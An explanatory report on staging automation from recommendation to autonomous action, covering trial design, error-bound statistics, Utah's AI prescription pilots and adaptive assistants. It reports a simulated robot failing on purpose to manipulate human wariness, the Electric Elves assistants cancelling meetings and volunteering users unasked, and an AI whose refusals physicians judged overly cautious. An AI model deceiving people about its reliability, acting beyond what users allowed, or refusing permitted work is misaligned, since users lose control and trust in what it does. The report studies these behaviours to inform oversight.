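The robot's share, *γ*, was 0 or 0.2 in the low-autonomy rounds and 0.6 or 0.8 in the high-autonomy rounds. Half the participants went from low to high and half from high to low. With only 12 people per order, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the orders only if it was very large, about 1.2 standard deviations. The robot's own path was also exactly right, so participants had no bad automation to learn about.

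Staging can also mean starting with the cases that matter least. M. Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot clear three bottles, a can and a glass from a table while a person decided whether to step in. The robot either began with the bottles and left the glass until last, or began with the glass. When the glass came last, people stepped in to save it 31% less often in an online study, where 201 people watched videos of the robot, and 71% less often in a laboratory study with 20 people. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two orders.

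The robot never dropped anything, so every intervention was unnecessary and fewer were better. The same team then calculated that if the robot were going to fail with the glass nine times in ten, its best plan would be to reach for the glass first, while people were still wary enough to stop it. In another simulation, the robot could fail on purpose, and it sometimes fumbled the bottles to make the person wary again before it reached for the glass. This is a serious problem for measuring a rollout by how seldom people intervene, because starting with easy cases makes people less wary whether or not the system is reliable on the hard ones.

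### Three groups of managers

A fuller test could use the rota software and simulated weeks. Each manager would first write a few rotas by hand, so everyone started with similar practice, and then work through 60 past weeks over several days. The researchers would randomly assign managers to one of three groups.

| Group | Weeks 1–30 | Weeks 31–60 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | Software recommends | Software publishes |
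| Immediate | Software publishes | Software publishes |
| Recommendation only | Software recommends | Software recommends |

All three groups would see the same weeks in the same order, with the same rotas from the software. If the software was right 90% of the time, everyone would see the same three errors in the first 30 weeks, then the same seeded errors in the same places after week 30. Managers could correct a rota, whether draft or published, until the simulated week started, since otherwise one group might miss more errors because it had less time. They would learn afterwards whether the rota had been right and estimate the chance that the next one would be right. The researchers could compare these estimates with the software's real reliability.

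The effect of gradual introduction is the difference between the staged and immediate managers after week 30, when both groups supervise software that publishes by itself and only their histories differ. To measure the effect of the switch itself, the staged managers are compared with those who kept recommendations, since the two groups have the same history and differ only in the software's present authority. Fixed-level experiments already measure the difference between immediate and recommendation-only managers, which is the sum of these two effects. If managers who kept recommendations caught 60% of the seeded errors, staged managers 50% and immediate managers 40%, then staging would have raised the share caught by ten points and switching would have lowered it by ten. A clinic could conclude that a gradual switch is better than a sudden one, but that it shouldn't switch at all.

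The researchers would need to count errors in the first 30 weeks separately. Managers given staged automation may stop mistakes in that period that managers given immediate automation let through, and this is a benefit even if the two groups perform identically later.

A fourth group would be worth the expense if the budget allowed it. Its managers would spend an hour going through the software's past successes and failures, then go straight to automatic publication. Experience of a system's behaviour might be what helps people, with or without the power to approve its actions. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) reports that people who practised interactively in virtual reality before their drive trusted the automation more after its first failure than people who had watched a video or had no practice. Their trust then stayed level through later failures.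 The researchers call this better calibrated, but steady trust can still be too high or too low. If the fourth group did as well as the staged managers, the clinic could skip the 30 weeks of approvals.

### How many managers

Suppose the main outcome is whether a manager lets through the first seeded error after the switch. The number of people needed in each of two groups is approximately

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

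where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' error rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-tailed test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For a fall in commission errors from 20.4% to 4.5%, the rates that Manzey and colleagues found without and with an early failure, this gives

*n* = (0.915 + 0.381)² / 0.159² = 66.4

or 67 people per group, and 201 for the three groups.

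That figure is the most optimistic one. Testing all three pairs of groups at a combined 5% level raises it to 89 per group. The formula also assumes a smooth curve, which a handful of errors doesn't follow, and correcting for this raises the figure to 102. If a fifth of the managers drop out, the researchers have to recruit 128 per group, or 384 in all.

The expected effect also comes from research on early failures, and nobody knows whether staging changes behaviour as much. Small experiments with striking results tend to overestimate effects. If staging only halved the error rate, from 20.4% to 10.2%, the study would need 195 people per group by the same formula, before any corrections.

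Showing each manager several seeded errors helps, though less than one might hope, because a careless manager tends to miss all of them. With *m* errors per person and a correlation *ρ* between one person's results, the required number becomes

*n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / *m*

If each manager faced five errors, with a correlation of 0.3 between her responses, the trial would need 30 people per group instead of 67. But a manager who learns that she missed the first error will probably read the next rota differently, so her later responses would measure how well she recovers from a failure. That is worth knowing, but a trial meant to measure the state managers are in when the switch happens has to rely on the first error, and so needs all 67 people per group.

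### Other explanations for a difference

Giving every group 60 rotas does not ensure that they all read the same number. A manager who has to approve drafts must at least open them, while one whose software publishes automatically may ignore half of them. If the staged managers did better, it might be because they had read more rotas. The researchers could require everyone to open every rota, but then automatic publication would no longer closely resemble real use. For a clinic's purposes, it is better to let managers choose which rotas to open and to record their choices.

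By week 40, staged managers have had only ten weeks of automatic publication, while immediate managers have had 40. No design can equalise both total experience and experience of the automatic stage, because the staged group spends part of its time in earlier stages. Seeding errors soon after the switch and again near the end would at least show whether any difference between the groups fades.

The effects of practice are harder to separate from those of trust. Thirty weeks of correcting drafts may teach managers to write better rotas, and managers who write better rotas catch more errors however much they trust the software. To show how much of the advantage comes from skill, each manager could write a rota by hand at the end of the trial, and someone who doesn't know which group the manager was in could mark it.

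Real software often improves during the recommendation stage, which also complicates the comparison. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a framework for AI agents in which each human correction becomes an example that steers later output within hours. Managers in the staged group would then supervise better software, and fewer mistakes would reach the wards even if the managers had learned nothing. To isolate the effect on people, an experiment has to freeze the software or give every group the same updates on the same dates. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (2024) had the opposite problem. The study was meant to show that a robot improved with use, but its users might have been getting faster because the controls had become familiar, so a second group was added to tell the two effects apart.

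Letting people choose when to switch spoils the comparison. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment in which participants sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt. They start by doing all the work themselves and can hand over as much as they like to a robot that can manage 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces. This measures reliance precisely, as a share of the work, but it can't show whether handing over slowly is wise, because people who do so are probably more careful to begin with. Weber and Taneja's rule can bias the comparison the opposite way. It promotes a skill when people rarely correct it and someone authorises the change, so a manager who has stopped reading might get automatic publication first, unless reviewers are checked separately, as Weber and Taneja recommend.

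Following a single group over time cannot show whether gradual automation made people more comfortable with delegating. *DoubleAgents* (2025) studied 10 people over two consecutive days as they used an agent that coordinates plans between people, to see whether their comfort with delegating increased. Any increase could come from experience with the agent's recommendations or from spending a second day with the same program.

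Dropouts can bias a comparison between randomised groups. In the maths-test experiment, 208 people quit before finishing their forecasts, and the researchers replaced them. If the people who most disliked having to use the model were more likely to quit, those who remained in that group would have been unusually tolerant of it, and the true effect of control would be larger than 18 points. If bored participants left the other groups, the effect could be smaller. The results of the managers' trial should include the number of dropouts in each group and a test of how much they could change the findings. For example, if 60 of 67 staged managers finished and 3 of them missed the error, their error rate would be 5%. If all 7 who left would also have missed it, the rate would be 15%, and most of the apparent benefit would disappear.

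### Trials in working clinics

Simulations leave out how nurses react, so the switch eventually has to be tested at work. Randomising individual managers is awkward when they share an office and cover for one another, so it is easier to randomise whole sites. In a *stepped-wedge trial*, every site starts under the old arrangement and changes to the new one on a randomly assigned date, so no site is permanently denied it. Public health researchers used this design in the Gambia in the 1980s, when vaccination teams added the hepatitis B vaccine to infants' injections on different dates until the programme covered the whole country.

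Twelve clinics could all begin with recommendations, and three chosen at random could move to automatic publication every three months. The analysis would then fit

outcome = clinic's usual level + effect of the season + *θ* × switched + chance

where *switched* is 1 once a clinic has changed over and 0 before, and *θ* is the effect of switching. Clinics that haven't yet switched show what the season would have done anyway, so a bad winter for staff sickness doesn't count against the software.

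This arrangement measures the downside of the switch, but it doesn't compare gradual with immediate automation, because every clinic begins with recommendations. That comparison would require randomly assigning clinics to recommendation stages of different lengths, including zero. A hospital group might reasonably refuse to let any clinic skip the stage, but it could still compare three months with nine, which would show whether a longer stage is worth having.

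The small number of errors is a bigger obstacle. Twelve clinics produce 624 rotas a year, of which about 62 would be wrong, while the simplest two-group calculation above requires 134 chances to miss an error. Errors at one clinic also resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independent one would. A dispatch centre would collect enough errors far sooner, but that wouldn't make up for having few sites, because even a thousand decisions by one dispatcher reveal little about other dispatchers.

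A single clinic can instead automate only some kinds of case. The software might publish the rotas for some wards by itself while the manager still approves the rest, so she serves as her own comparison. Organisations that do this usually begin with whatever looks safest, as Weber and Taneja's framework does by promoting an agent one skill at a time. If the safest wards go first, they may have fewer errors because they are safer, not because publication is automatic. The clinic should list the wards that are ready to switch and choose half of them at random.

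Even then, the two halves affect each other. Time saved on the automatic wards may go into checking the others, which would make approval look better than it is. Trust can also spill over, as it did between unrelated tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. Randomising sites avoids most of this but requires many more sites.

Any of these trials would benefit from a silent trial first. If ten clinics ran the software silently for 20 weeks, they would have 200 unseen drafts, with about 20 errors among them if the software was right 90% of the time. Those errors would show how large the main trial had to be and which kinds of ward were ready, and would supply realistic mistakes to seed. The software must produce a draft each week, however. In the first stage of Weber and Taneja's framework, the agent only observes people and produces no output, which may help it learn but provides no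 drafts to check for errors.

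## How many good recommendations justify automatic action

The manager has approved a long run of draft rotas without finding a mistake, and the clinic wants to know whether it can now let the software publish them by itself. If somebody had checked each draft against the right answer, 299 without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the software is wrong less than 1% of the time. Approvals are weaker evidence, because a reviewer who misses most errors could approve 299 drafts in a row even if the software were wrong 7% of the time.

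### What an acceptance record leaves out

Acceptance can be higher or lower than accuracy. Tom, the careful manager described earlier, accepted 82% of the proposals from software that was right 90% of the time. If *a* is the software's accuracy, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the share of right proposals the reviewer rejects, then

acceptance rate = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

and therefore

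*a* = (acceptance rate + *c* − 1) / (*c* − *f*)

For Tom, this gives 0.62/0.689, or 90%. For Ruth, who accepts everything, it gives zero divided by zero, so her record is compatible with any accuracy. A clinic can estimate *c* by seeding errors, but to estimate *f* someone has to review the rejected drafts.

The record also omits corrections that people make outside the software. If a manager approves a draft schedule on Monday and swaps two nurses by phone on Thursday to fix a mistake in it, the draft still appears in the software's log as a success. Following wrong advice can also make it look right. If the software forecasts a quiet weekend and the manager schedules so few nurses that the ward sends patients to another hospital, the ward's figures will show a quiet weekend.

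Another problem is that nobody finds out how rejected proposals would have worked. If the clinic judges drafts only by what happened on the ward, it knows that 80 of the 82 drafts Tom accepted went well, but nothing about the 18 he rejected. The software was right 80% of the time if all 18 were bad, and 98% if all were good. Collecting more drafts won't narrow that range if Tom keeps rejecting the same share. It would help to have a second manager judge the rejected drafts without being told that Tom had rejected them.

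### A run without errors

Suppose an independent checker examines *n* drafts and finds them all right. If the software's true error rate is *r*, and errors occur independently, the chance of such a run is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The clinic can rule out any error rate that would make the run improbable, which by convention means a chance of no more than 5%:

(1 − *r*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

For an error rate of 1%, the clinic needs 299 clean drafts, because 0.99^n first falls below 0.05 at n = 299. Dividing 3 by the number of drafts gives almost the same error rate and is easier to remember.

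If the checker finds one error, the clinic has to add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none:

(1 − *r*)^*n* + *nr*(1 − *r*)^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05

One error raises the requirement to 473 drafts, and two errors raise it to 628. At one rota a week, even 299 drafts would take almost six years.

The test often rejects good software. A system that is wrong 0.5% of the time, half the error rate the clinic allows, has a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. A system that is wrong once in a thousand cases still has only a 74% chance. A clinic that plans for 473 drafts and tolerates one error is less likely to reject good software by chance.

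Real errors also tend to cluster, which the formula ignores. If the software mishandles every week in which the clocks change, a 299-week record from one clinic will contain only about a dozen weeks that could reveal the problem.

### When reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who catches a share *c* of the wrong drafts notices errors at a rate of *r* × *c*. After 299 approvals with no noticed error, the upper bound on *r* × *c* is 1%, so the upper bound on *r* is 1% divided by *c*. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, the share of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command, the software could be wrong up to about 7% of the time. To bring that bound down to 1%, the clinic would need 2,202 approvals with no noticed error, or 373 with Tom's catch rate of 80%.

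The catch rate is also an estimate. A manager who stops 16 of 20 seeded errors may be catching as few as 56% of errors, in which case 299 clean approvals put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.8%. Improving the review can therefore save time compared with lengthening it.

Even a poor reviewer's record can be used to estimate how many errors automatic publishing would add. Approval stops *r* × *c* errors per draft, so removing it adds the same number. Whatever the manager's catch rate, 299 approvals without a noticed error show that publishing automatically would add less than one error per hundred rotas, as long as the work stays the same. However, 7% of the rotas may already be wrong.

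### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah has made an unusually explicit attempt to set a criterion for switching from recommendation to automatic action. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had authorised an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe oral medicines.

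In a Utah program for AI prescriptions, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. For up to 500 patients after that, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician then reviews every case. Later, physicians review only a sample. Published accounts differ on the details. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which relays the company's description, two physicians independently approve each early prescription, and the final stage uses a 10% sample every month. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one physician and a weekly sample.

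If each patient gets one prescription, runs without a noticed error would give these upper bounds on the error rate:

| Clean run | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | 3.0% | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| 500 cases | 0.6% | 0.7% | 4.4% |

Physicians who know that a patient will use the cream probably do much better than 13.6%. Two physicians who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96% if their misses were independent, but they may well miss the same errors if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

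The pilot can advance despite some disagreement with physicians, though. According to ABC News, the targets for advancing include 95% agreement and no serious adverse events. The state must also approve the move in writing, and the first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks, respectively.

Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet the agreement target, but that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10%. A system that physicians would disagree with 7% of the time has a 29% chance of meeting the target. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, so the target is slightly lower than the agreement rate the company reports.

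Two dermatologists may prefer different creams, so some disagreements are not errors, and for a low-risk treatment the target may be reasonable. The safety target is less informative than it sounds, because serious reactions to creams should be rare even when the choice of cream is mediocre. We would expect to see none in 100 patients whether the recommendations were good or mediocre. Patients who join in the fourth week may also have had only a few days of treatment when the company applies to move on.

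The requirement for written approval is valuable because it gives the decision to somebody who doesn't profit from granting it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also provides for outside auditors to receive data for statistical validation.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a proposed state law that would treat the stages very differently. Under the draft of 24 November 2026, a "meaningful" review must happen before the output reaches the patient. Sampling, reviewing afterwards, or letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it wouldn't count. Even prior approval wouldn't count if the clinician has too many cases, too little time or too little information.

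This is a sensible definition of protection, but it doesn't settle what counts as evidence. Reviewing all 500 prescriptions afterwards can reveal the error rate just as accurately as approving them beforehand, and perhaps more accurately, because the reviewer may also learn how the patients fared. But patients then receive their prescriptions before anybody has checked them.

### Agreement between doctors and the AI

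An older Utah pilot has produced more data. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through an AI service from Doctronic. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved.

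The company has publicly cited the 97%. Accepting approval from either physician makes the review more lenient than using one physician. If each catches 80% of wrong renewals and they judge independently, both will object to only 64% of them, whereas requiring both to approve would stop 96%. Some of the first physicians' objections were surely needless, and a second opinion is a fair way to find out, but then a second physician should also review a sample of the approvals.

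The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these decisions and thought the rest overly cautious. Across renewals and refusals, the first physician agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report the two agreement rates separately. This is better than combining them because a wrong refusal usually means the patient has to see a doctor, while a wrong renewal can put someone in hospital.

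All of these physicians judged the renewals from the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers who found no evidence in the public documents that the system can see laboratory results, although some of the medicines require blood tests for safe use. A physician who reads only the AI's notes can't notice a worrying blood test either, so two reviewers would both miss it. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records.

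By September, the service had received 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. Nonalgorithmic reports that in 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If they reviewed 600 renewals, the error rate was 2.2%, and the true rate could be as high as 3.4%. With 13 errors already recorded, the company would need more than 2,000 reviewed renewals to show that the rate is below 1%. The company reports no adverse events, and the state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review its figures.

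In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, arguing in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. It invited the board to look at how often the AI and physicians agreed. But the argument depends on how many wrong renewals the physicians catch, and agreement rates don't measure that, since agreement would be perfect if physicians approved everything.

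### What a silent trial adds

In a silent trial, clinicians never see the system's advice, so it can't influence them, and every proposal can be compared with an independent decision, including proposals that a reviewer would have rejected. If experts then settle the disagreements correctly, and check a sample of the agreements in case both sides were wrong, the clinic can estimate *r* directly. It needs 299 clean cases for a bound of 1%, however inattentive its reviewers would have been. Ten clinics could collect 300 rotas in 30 weeks.

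Someone has to settle disagreements between the AI and the clinician, because the clinician isn't always right. Doctronic's proposal to the state, attached to the draft agreement, describes a comparison of its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them. Experts reviewed the mismatches and judged the AI better in 36.1% of them. Counting every mismatch as an AI error would have made the AI look considerably worse than it was.

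The same study shows the risk of testing an AI on one task and then automating another. It found that the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. In an article about refills, Fortune (2026) reports the company's claim that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a heart patient should stay on the same drug. For refills, the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals.

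A silent trial doesn't show how carefully the manager will review drafts once she sees them, so the clinic would still need to plant errors in some drafts to estimate what share she catches.

### Different cases and different harms

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate for one type of case. Suppose 299 error-free rotas include 270 for ordinary weeks and 29 for weeks with public holidays. This record supports an upper bound of 1.1% on the error rate for ordinary weeks, but only 9.8% for holiday weeks. The clinic has good grounds to automate the ordinary weeks and should keep approving the holiday rotas itself.

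The two published descriptions of Doctronic's criterion differ on this point. Fortune says that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarises a commentary by the health law professor Michelle Mello, says they review the first 250 patients. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals in one category, the upper bound on that category's error rate would be 1.2%. If the 250 patients were spread over 190 medicines, there would be little more than one case per medicine.

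Testing each kind of case separately also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If software is wrong 1% of the time on each of ten kinds of case, and the clinic tests each kind with 299 cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one kind passes. That risk may be tolerable if the clinic plans to keep sampling, but the clinic shouldn't take a pass as proof that the software is better on that kind than on the others.

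Errors vary in how much harm they do as well as how often they occur. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic graded early disagreements between its AI and clinicians by medical risk, and that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". These grades are more useful than a count alone, but it would be better if someone outside the company assigned them.

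Counting good recommendations soon becomes impractical for the most harmful errors. If an unsafe night shift does 100 times as much harm as ignoring a nurse's preference, then one unsafe shift in 2,000 rotas does as much harm as one ignored preference in 20. To show that unsafe shifts are rarer than that, the clinic would need 5,990 rotas without one, which would take 115 years at one rota a week.

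It would do better to prevent such errors with a separate, simple check, such as one that blocks any rota without a senior nurse on each night. In Utah, for example, Doctronic's system has hard stops against dispensing controlled drugs. Another option is to leave the dangerous cases to people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, after safety concerns, several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, were removed from the list the AI may renew.

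### Repeated looks and new versions

The clinic has to choose the number of cases before it starts. Suppose it plans to switch after 299 clean drafts, but the software makes one error, so the clinic extends the test to 473 drafts with one error allowed. Software with a 1% error rate would pass either test alone no more than 5% of the time, but it would pass at least one of them 7.6% of the time. Adding a third attempt, at 628 drafts with two errors allowed, raises this to 9.3%.

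Starting the count again after each error is worse. Software that is wrong 1% of the time will produce a clean run of 299 after about 1,900 cases on average, so a dispatch centre making 200 decisions a day would get its clean run in about ten days just by waiting, even if the software had not improved.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned looks. With two looks at 2.5% each, the first requires 368 clean cases instead of 299. The clinic can still look for reasons to stop as often as it likes, because stopping early can't let bad software through.

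A software update can make the old record irrelevant. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune its system to approve more renewals, since physicians had found many refusals overly cautious. Those overly cautious refusals were about 9% of all cases in the first five months. If the AI had approved them, they would have made up roughly one in nine of its renewals, and the earlier record of renewals would have contained no cases like them. A looser setting might also approve renewals that physicians would have refused.

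Repeating the whole recommendation stage after every update would be excessive. The clinic can run the new version on stored cases and compare its output with the old version's. If the two choose the same treatment in 480 of 500 cases, experts need to judge only the 20 that changed, because their verdicts on the others still apply. This works well for a system that chooses from a short list, but badly for one that writes each rota slightly differently every time. The comparison also does not test the new version on kinds of case missing from the stored set, so after a large change it is still worthwhile to have people approve recommendations again for a short period.

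### When to take authority back

The clinic also needs a criterion for returning to recommendations, and should write it before switching to automatic action, while nobody has an interest in explaining errors away. Utah can modify or cancel the Doctronic pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. However, having the power to stop a system doesn't settle when to use it.

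A simple rule might be to return to approval after any serious error, or after two errors of any kind in 100 randomly sampled cases. The second part of the rule would work like this:

| True error rate | Chance of switching back if reviewers catch every error | Chance if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9% | 3% |
| 2% | 60% | 26% |
| 5% | 96% | 72% |

The rule seldom interrupts good software and usually stops software that has become much worse, but it is unreliable when software has become only moderately worse. It is also slow. If a service issues 300 prescriptions a month and physicians check a random 10%, they need more than three months to review 100. At an error rate of 5%, the service would issue about 50 wrong prescriptions in that time. Checking a larger share just after a switch or an update would shorten the delay when it matters most.

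In the final stage of the acne pilot, physicians will also review every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. This should find harmful errors sooner than random sampling alone, but these cases need to be counted separately from the random sample. They will contain more errors than usual, so mixing the two would make the system look worse than it is. Relying on complaints alone would miss some failures and overstate how well the system works, because a patient whose cream does nothing may stop using it without telling anyone.

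## How software assistants decide whether to suggest, ask or act

A clinic that moves from approving rotas to publishing them automatically makes one decision for all future weeks. Software can also decide case by case, publishing an ordinary week's rota but asking about a week with a public holiday. Researchers have built assistants that do this since the early 1990s, mostly for calendars and email. Such an assistant needs an estimate of how likely the user is to want an action, and a rule for how high that likelihood must be before it acts.

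### A scheduler that learned by watching

Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, described a program that started out by only keeping records. Each time its user accepted, declined or moved a meeting, the program stored the decision along with 32 details of the situation, such as who had called the meeting and how full the week was. When a new invitation arrived, it found the five most similar situations in its memory and predicted the response that fitted them best. It also calculated its confidence in the prediction:

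confidence = [1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) / (*d*₂/*n*₂)] × (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/5

Here *d*₁ is the distance to the most similar case in which the user gave the predicted response, and *n*₁ is how many of the five cases had that response and were similar enough to count. The other two quantities are the same measures for different responses. Suppose the user accepted four of the five invitations, the nearest at a distance of 2, and declined the fifth, at a distance of 4. The program predicts acceptance with a confidence of 1 − (2/4)/(4/1), or 0.875. If only one accepted and one declined invitation were similar enough to count, at the same distances, its confidence would be 0.2.

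Maes and Kozierok, in *Learning Interface Agents*, let the user set two confidence thresholds. The program suggests an action when its confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and lists the action in a report the user can read later. Each kind of action has its own pair of thresholds, so users can require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. They might also let the program act alone only on meetings that are still some way off, which leaves time to undo a mistake.

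A confidence of 0.875 measures how closely the new case resembles old ones, not the chance that the prediction is right, so users can't choose a threshold just by deciding how much risk they will accept. Kozierok and Maes planned to show each user a graph of the program's past predictions, right and wrong, with its confidence in each. A user who saw no wrong predictions above 0.6 could set the do-it threshold there. But if only ten predictions were above 0.6, the true error rate there could still be as high as 26%.

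Maes and Kozierok also argued that a program which improves gradually gives its user time to learn how it makes decisions, so trust can grow. They thought it would probably be a bad idea to give people a very capable and autonomous assistant from the start, and cited the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that such an assistant would leave them feeling they had lost control.

This is plausible, but their test couldn't show it, because the users were simulated and had no trust to gain or lose. They invented a professor, her director and six students, gave each of them habits and preferences, and ran seven copies of the program through several months of meetings. Wrong predictions became rarer, and the program's confidence in them stayed low, which is good evidence that it learned.

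The program stored each accepted suggestion as if the user had made the choice unprompted, which could have worked against calibration. If she approved a wrong suggestion without reading it, the program would treat the mistake as an example of what she wanted and become more confident about repeating it. Giving accepted suggestions less weight than unprompted decisions would reduce the problem.

### When asking beats acting

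*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) replaced the hand-set threshold with a calculation. Horvitz's program, LookOut, worked with Microsoft's Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and drafted an appointment for her to edit and save. The version Horvitz described had initially learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

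The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, an option's expected value is

*p* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value if unwanted)

Suppose the action is to accept an invitation on the user's behalf, with these values:

| | Wanted | Unwanted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −90 | 100*p* − 90 |
| Ask | 8 | −2 | 10*p* − 2 |
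| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10*p* − 2 is above zero, that is, when *p* is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 100*p* − 90 is greater than 10*p* − 2. That simplifies to 90*p* > 88, so the assistant should act only when *p* is above about 0.98. When *p* is 0.95, acting is worth 5 on average, which is better than doing nothing, but asking is worth 7.5.

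Any two options can be compared in the same way. If the bolder one gains *g* when the user wants the action and loses *l* when she doesn't, it is the better choice when *p* is above

*l* / (*g* + *l*)

Acting instead of asking gains 2 if the user wants the action, because it spares them the nuisance of a question, and loses 88 if they don't. The assistant should therefore act without asking only when the probability that the user wants the action is above 88/90. If an undo button cut the harm of an unwanted action from 90 to 10, the threshold would fall to 8/10. Maes and Kozierok had the same intuition about actions that are hard to reverse, and Horvitz's rule quantifies it.

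The values also depend on the moment, since a question is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. If this lowers the value of asking by 5, the assistant should ask only when *p* is between 0.7 and 0.92. If it lowers the value by 7 or more, the assistant should never ask, and should act whenever *p* is above 0.9. The rule therefore makes an assistant act without asking more readily when its user is busy. This is correct if the harm of an unwanted action is still 90, but a busy user may take longer to notice the action, which would make it more harmful.

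To avoid interrupting busy users, LookOut delayed its offer until they had probably finished reading a message, based on Horvitz's measurements of how long people spent on a message before opening the calendar. If a user ignored its question, it withdrew. If it couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it displayed the most likely week instead of guessing a day. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz didn't report whether people with LookOut scheduled meetings faster or came to trust it appropriately.

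The value of asking also depends on how well people answer. The table assumes that the user refuses every unwanted action. If she approves some, the average loss from asking about an unwanted action is 2 for the interruption plus a share of the 90.

| Unwanted actions the user refuses | When the assistant should ask |
|---|---|
| 100% | *p* between 0.20 and 0.98 |
| 80% | *p* between 0.71 and 0.97 |
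| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test of approval prompts | Never |

With these values, asking can be the best option only if the user refuses more than 22% of unwanted actions. Below that rate, the assistant should act if *p* is above 0.9 and otherwise stay silent, because asking people who approve without reading mostly just delays the action. In practice, people probably refuse more often when unwanted actions are common, so asking may still be worthwhile when the assistant is very unsure.

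The rule also needs accurate probabilities. If an assistant acts on predictions that it rates as 98% likely to be right, but only 90% of them are, acting is worth 0 on average, while asking an attentive user would have been worth 7.

### Five minutes of silence

LookOut could give up on an unanswered question because nobody else was waiting for the answer, but in Electric Elves other people could be. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this system, which a research group at the University of Southern California tried on its own members from 2000. Each member had a software assistant, called Friday, that could tell colleagues its user would be late, reschedule a meeting, order lunch or volunteer its user to give a presentation.

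The assistants began in a training mode. For each decision, the assistant recorded about a dozen details and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees, which are sets of branching questions that lead to a choice. One tree chose the action, and the other chose whether to ask. The training mode was thus a small-scale recommendation stage in which users could let the assistant act alone in some kinds of cases but not others.

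Early tests went well, but later an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for a reply while the user's colleagues sat in a meeting room. The developers therefore made the assistant act on its own best guess if the user said nothing for five minutes.

Tambe and Pynadath had helped to build the system, but understanding it didn't protect them from its mistakes once it ran around the clock. Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division's director and volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the time limit expired. One assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

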